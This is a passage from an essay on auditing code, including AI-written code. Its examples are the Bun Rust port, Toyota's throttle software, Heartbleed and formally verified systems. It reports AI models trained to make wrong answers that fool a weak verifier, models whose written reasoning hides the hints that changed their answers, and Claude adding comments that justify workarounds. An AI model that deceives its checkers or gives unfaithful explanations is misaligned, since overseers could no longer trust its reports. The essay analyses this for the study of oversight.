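The Zig line and its Rust translation both add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always adds the file, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the part that adds the file, from the version that users get. As a result, a feature for reloading web pages stopped working in some cases, though it still worked in the version that developers use for debugging. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily approve the translation, and its resemblance to the original would make her more confident.

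The developers have fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. By the usual standards of software, this was a great success. Sumner adds that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust, because the translation kept the structure. In Naur's terms, the team already had the theory of the program and kept it.

That makes the port a poor guide to new programs. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the port needed an engineer who knew the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. The old program defined the right answer for almost every input. When a language model writes a program that has no earlier version, somebody has to decide what the right answers are before any test can check them.

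Rust did make it easier for people to find code that bypasses memory protections. Unlike Zig, it requires programmers to mark this code with the word `unsafe`, so a simple search finds all of it. Bun has about 27,000 lines of such code, which one person could read in little more than a week.

### Writing for a weaker reader

Developers could also train language models to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a stronger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, the stronger model earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated the cycle so that the verifier kept learning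 from the latest wrong solutions.

The researchers then asked people to judge solutions within a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though a small model had shaped them. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check. But the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

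People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so training can evidently make wrong answers more convincing as well as make right answers clearer. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying a weak reviewer needs to know which is happening. That was easy to tell here because the problems had short solutions and a single correct answer. With a 4,000-line world model, the developer would need another way to tell whether it is wrong.

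It is easier to ask the AI to explain its code, but the explanation can be wrong, as LILO's incorrect descriptions of drawing functions showed. Explanations can also hide a problem. During the port of Bun, Claude began adding long comments that justified workarounds, and Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He says the problem stopped within hours.

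A reader can test a comment about what code does by running the code, but an explanation of why the AI wrote it is much harder to check. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, and the study used exam questions rather than programs. Still, an auditor who reads that an agent chose a design for speed has no good reason to assume that speed was the actual reason.

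Accurate explanations don't help either if nobody acts on them. One of Bun's regressions came from a number Claude had set to 64, where the original program used 2,048. The comment above it correctly described the value as a placeholder until a later phase of the work, but the value was left in. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

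## What auditors gain from having the text

An auditor who has a program's full source can read it, run analysis tools on it, or check a proof about it. Only reading depends on how much a person can take in, so the text can still be useful when the program is too large for anyone to read.

Toyota's throttle software is a good test of what auditors can learn from reading a program, because two outside teams inspected it for months and disagreed about what they found. From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls how much air the engine gets and so how much power it produces. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a program moved the valve. After some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA's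 engineers whether the electronics could be responsible.

### Four months with Toyota's code

Reports of unintended acceleration were rare, about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. The *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) says that NASA's engineers never found a car that would reproduce a large acceleration on demand, so they had to work from the design. They had "unrestricted access" to drawings, source code and Toyota's engineers, and to cars that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained.

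The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, mainly on the 2005 Camry. According to NASA's software appendix, the code could not leave offices that Toyota controlled. The comments were in Japanese, so the team used translation software and an interpreter. It met with Toyota's engineers four times a day, and they passed new questions to colleagues in Japan overnight. The team asked most questions several times to make sure it had understood the answers.

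The program had more than 280,000 lines. At the speed of Hofmeister's programmers, one person could read it in about eleven weeks, so the team had time to read every line once. But the program consisted of many tasks that interrupted one another, and reading each line once would not show all the ways the tasks could interact.

NASA therefore relied heavily on tools. Three programs searched the code for suspicious patterns without running it, and their warnings overlapped remarkably little. For the parts it thought most likely to cause acceleration, the team also used model checking, which explores every possible execution of a simplified model of the software. The model checker found several potential problems, but they all required unrealistic delays, and none led to acceleration.

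The team also compared the code with Toyota's own programming rules, which ban base-eight numbers and assignments like `b = a++`, the two habits that made the earlier two-line C example so confusing. Toyota's programmers generally obeyed the first ban, but NASA counted 61 violations of the second.

NASA reported that its tools found no software defect that could by itself cause unintended acceleration. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". A press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation quotes a NASA engineer as saying that NASA "found no evidence" of an electronic cause. That statement is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from it that NASA had shown the electronics were safe.

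NASA made one of its most concrete discoveries by taking apart a pedal. A thin crystal of tin, which could not have been found by reading source code, had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited the sensors. This made the car respond jumpily and, combined with a second fault of a particular kind, could in theory have led to unintended acceleration.

### Eighteen months with the same code

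Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software for devices, examined the code for people suing Toyota. He describes the work in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013). From January 2012 he led a team of seven in a secure room in Maryland, and his report ran to more than 800 pages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that was very critical of Toyota, says guards let nobody bring paper in or out, or wear a belt or a watch.

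Barr concluded that the software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration. His slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, explain how. The software ran 24 tasks, and a single wrong bit in the operating system's memory could stop one of them. One task, known at the trial as Task X, calculated the throttle setting from the pedal and also ran all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the car would also lose those fail-safes. In one test, disabling the task made a Camry accelerate for 30 seconds without any fail-safe acting.

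Barr says that NASA had lacked some important facts:

- The program had 4,096 bytes of memory for keeping track of unfinished function calls. Toyota told NASA that the program used at most 41 percent of this. Barr calculated 94 percent, which leaves about 246 bytes, and his figure did not include functions that call themselves. He says Toyota's calculation had left out about 350 functions.
- NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct wrong bits. Barr says that it couldn't.
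- A second chip monitored the main processor. NASA never received its source code, and Toyota didn't have a copy either, because a supplier had written it.

Barr was a paid expert for one side, so his account calls for some caution. But if he is right, even "unrestricted access" left NASA without part of the safety system's code, and its team took Toyota's word for facts it could have tried to check. Barr had much more time to check them.

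The two teams disagreed more about what the text proved than about the text itself. In his 2013 article, Barr says his team found the defects that caused unintended acceleration, which NASA had been unable to find. But he concedes on one of his slides that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty. He had shown that the software could behave dangerously once something corrupted its memory, but not that anything had corrupted the memory of the car in the lawsuit, or what might have done so.

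Barr's explanation of the crash also assumed that the driver had her foot on the brake when Task X stopped and never fully lifted it. Otherwise the monitoring chip would have cut the engine's power. He thought the assumption plausible because many people who pump the brake don't fully release it, but nobody could check from the code what the driver had done.

An Oklahoma jury decided in October 2013 that the software had caused the crash, which killed the passenger and injured the driver. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The verdict is weak evidence about the software. According to Safety Research & Strategies, the plaintiffs' own lawyer said the verdict rested partly on two skid marks, which suggested that the driver had been braking.

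A detailed log might have settled the matter, but the car didn't keep one. NASA noted that no one could recover the software's state from before an incident, and that the car's recorders did not even register when a processor restarted. A program keeps a useful log only if its designers build one in. Without that record, people could use the source code to work out what could have happened, but they still disagreed about what did happen.

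Counting broken coding rules didn't help much. NASA checked 35 rules from an industry standard and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked a fuller set and found 81,514. At the trial, another expert, Philip Koopman, cited a rule of thumb of about one major bug for every 30 violations. By that measure, Barr's violations would mean about 2,700 major bugs, but the count doesn't show where any of them are. NASA had warned that breaking one of Toyota's own rules doesn't automatically create a risk.

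Testing every combination of failures was also impractical. Each of the 24 tasks could be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations. At one test a minute, trying each combination once would take about 32 years for a single driving situation.

Other experts could not repeat either inspection because the code was secret. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) had already complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the agency and NASA reached their conclusions.

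### A missing check in public code

Publishing code lets more people inspect it, but someone still has to do the work. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 a new version included a "heartbeat", a message that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The message contains some text and states how long the text is, and the other computer sends the same text back. In simplified form, the program did this:

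```
read the text and its stated length
copy that many characters into the reply, starting from the text
send the reply
```

If someone sent one letter and gave its length as 64,000, the reply contained the letter and then almost 64,000 characters of whatever came next in the computer's memory. That could include passwords and encryption keys. The program should have checked that the text was as long as the message claimed.

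One developer had written the feature, and another reviewed and accepted it. The code was public, but the mistake, which became known as Heartbleed, went unnoticed for about two years. In spring 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently. Mehta was reading the code line by line, while Codenomicon was working on a testing tool. The internet company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable by then.

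Each line of the faulty code did something reasonable. The fault was an omission, like a stakeholder missing from a world model. OpenSSL also had very few people to look for such faults. It received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full-time.

Mehta found the fault by reading the code, so reading can be useful. Thousands of people could have read the code, but that was no evidence that any of them had read this part carefully. People can also deliberately write code that misleads reviewers, so a review that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the author may have something to hide.

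### Kroll's case against relying on disclosure

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an organisation accountable for automated decisions.

Having a program's text isn't enough, because most people can't read code, and even experts can't always tell what a program will do by reading it, as Rice's theorem implies. An organisation could also publish one program and use another. Even the right program may not explain a decision that involved chance. Suppose a government uses a program to choose immigrants by lottery. The code may draw names fairly, but auditors can't tell from it whether an official ran it five times and kept the result that included a friend.

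Kroll and colleagues base their claim that disclosure isn't necessary on cryptography. Before making any decisions, a tax agency could publish a *commitment* to its secret rules for choosing whom to audit. The commitment doesn't reveal the rules, but the agency can't change them later without being caught. The agency could then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that a particular decision followed from the committed rules and the taxpayer's data, without revealing the rules. Taxpayers would know that the agency had applied the same rules to everyone, and tax evaders wouldn't learn what to avoid.

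These methods show that the agency followed its rules, but not that the rules are fair or sensible. A court or regulator would still have to examine the rules, or the agency would have to prove something more about them, such as that they ignore a taxpayer's religion.

Toyota's software supports the claim that disclosure isn't sufficient, since both teams had the source code and still disagreed about the cause. It gives less support to the claim that disclosure isn't necessary. Barr could calculate how much memory the program needed because he had the code, and nobody would have asked Toyota for a cryptographic proof about a weakness they hadn't thought of. Kroll's alternatives to disclosure work best when people already know which property they want to check.

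### AI systems that find old mistakes

AI systems have recently found serious faults in public code that people had missed for decades. In August 2025 DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair faults in open-source programs without human help. DARPA reports that the finalists together found 54 of the faults the organisers had planted, or 86 percent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that the organisers hadn't planted.

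OpenSSL announced twelve security faults in January 2026. AISLE, which builds AI security tools, says its system found all twelve and that some had been in the code since the 1990s. OpenSSL had received far more money and attention after Heartbleed, so its code was no longer neglected.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it.

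AISLE and Anthropic were describing their own products and had good reason to choose impressive examples, but outsiders don't have to take their word for each fault. An AI system can supply an input that crashes the program, and the program's developers can confirm the fault by running the program on that input, without trusting the AI or understanding how it found the fault.

Auditors who use an AI system to look for faults in a program have to trust it when it finds none. Suppose a program contains ten faults, and the system has an 86 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, and an AI that reviews code written by a similar AI may repeat that AI's mistakes.

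False alarms take up human time as well. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, reported in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of the security reports the project had received that year described real vulnerabilities. Many of the others appeared to be AI-generated. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026. If every report came with an input that demonstrated the fault, developers could reject bad ones much faster.

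These results show that explicit systems have an advantage even when no one understands them as a whole. An AI that finds a fault in OpenSSL can point to a line for a person to correct, much as a person could correct a wrong assertion in Cyc.

### Certifying a program nobody has read

A search for faults can find many and still miss others. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to testing AI systems. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. People could conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average would still pass this test about 37 percent of the time, if its failures are independent. The estimate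 may also stop being valid if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

They therefore want a verifier to produce an "auditable proof certificate". It may seem odd that people could trust a certificate for a program that none of them has read, but a simple example shows how this can work. Suppose a library must never have more than 500 active cards, and its program contains a million instructions. The certificate could show that:

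1. when the program starts, there are no active cards;
2. for every instruction, if there are at most 500 active cards before it runs, there are at most 500 afterwards.

So there can never be more than 500, whatever order the instructions run in. A property that every instruction preserves is called an *invariant*. The checker has to examine a million instructions individually, but not the 500 billion pairs of them. A proof can therefore deal with the interactions that make large systems so hard for people to understand.

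Finding a suitable invariant is often very difficult, and Rice's theorem means that no method will succeed for every program. But it doesn't matter whether the certificate comes from a person, an AI or a lucky guess, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The checker can be very small. In HOL Light, a system for checking mathematical proofs, the part that people have to trust is about 400 lines long. Someone reading at the speed of Hofmeister's programmers could finish it in under 40 minutes, though understanding it properly would take longer.

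The best-known example of a verified program is seL4, the core of a small operating system. A team in Australia completed the main proof in 2009:

| Part of seL4 | Approximate lines |
|---|---|
| Program in C | 8,700 |
| Program in assembly language | 600 |
| Most abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

The proof shows that the C program does only what the specification allows. It took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. While writing it, the team found 144 faults in the C code that earlier testing had missed. Few people will read all 200,000 lines of the proof, but they don't have to, because a computer can check every step.

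The specification, however, is more than half as long as the C program. It is more abstract and leaves out many details, but an auditor who reads it instead of the code still saves less work than she might hope. The team later proved shorter statements about the specification, including one about preventing a program from changing data without permission. An auditor may care about only a few such statements, and can rely on the proofs to connect them to the code.

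The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions, but a proof about software always depends on some description of the machine that runs it. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory the processor was supposed to protect. A correct proof based on the processor's manual could not have ruled this out, because the processor didn't behave as the manual implied.

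### Where verified systems failed

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate work across several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They reviewed and tested the systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

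| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the outside world | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the teams had proved correct. The proofs had therefore worked for the protocols, but they relied on assumptions that were false. In the library example, the program might never activate more than 500 cards, but this is little help if a faulty printer driver produces two cards each time. A mistake in the verification tools can be worse, because it can make people think they have a proof when they don't.

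Fonseca's results are also good news for auditors, who can use a proof to identify the part of the system they can mostly leave alone and concentrate on the specification and the places where verified and unverified code meet. Most of the bugs were in the connecting code, which was a small part of what the three teams had to trust.

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI has a harder version of the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should cover all future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the safety specification. A verifier can't detect a missing effect, so a proof can be valid even when the world model is as wrong as the game with invented bids.

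### Proofs in bulk

People may soon have far more machine-checked proofs than they can read. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

If Lean accepts a proof, readers have very strong grounds for believing the formal statement at the end of it. They still have to find out whether that statement means what they think. For example, Lean accepts a proof of this statement about natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on:

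```
for all a and b:  a - b >= 0
```

Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. A Lean proof can therefore correctly show that 2 − 3 is not negative, but someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way would misunderstand what was proved. Outsiders reading the French tax rules had the same kind of difficulty with blank boxes.

A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Suppose someone proves that every network satisfying five conditions is secure. If the conditions contradict one another, no network satisfies them, so the theorem is true but useless. Horridge's example about films with no violence levels relied on the same logic.

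Mathematicians who use Lean know how its subtraction works, and much of mathematics already has standard definitions that many people have checked. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. If a mathematician needed one working day to understand each statement and the definitions behind it, 722 statements would take about three years, but a group of specialists could divide the work. Checking all the proofs by hand could take much longer.

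A safety specification for an AI system would have fewer tested definitions to build on than a mathematical proof does. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but "harm" and "causes" have no equally settled formal definitions. A proof checker doesn't test whether such definitions are good. They are part of the specification, which Ammann expects to be the main thing people have to trust once machines do the proofs.

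What an auditor gains from the text therefore depends on what she wants to know:

| Audit question | What explicit text contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system give this output? | The rules or lines that could have produced it | A record of what the system actually did, which Toyota's investigators lacked |
| Does this property always hold? | Something that tools can search and a verifier can check, possibly for every input | A correct statement of the property, a reliable checker and true assumptions |
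| What is missing? | A place to look for known kinds of omission, such as the missing length check in Heartbleed | An independent idea of what should be there |
| Does the model match the world? | Stated assumptions that people can question and test one at a time | Measurements, and people who know the subject |
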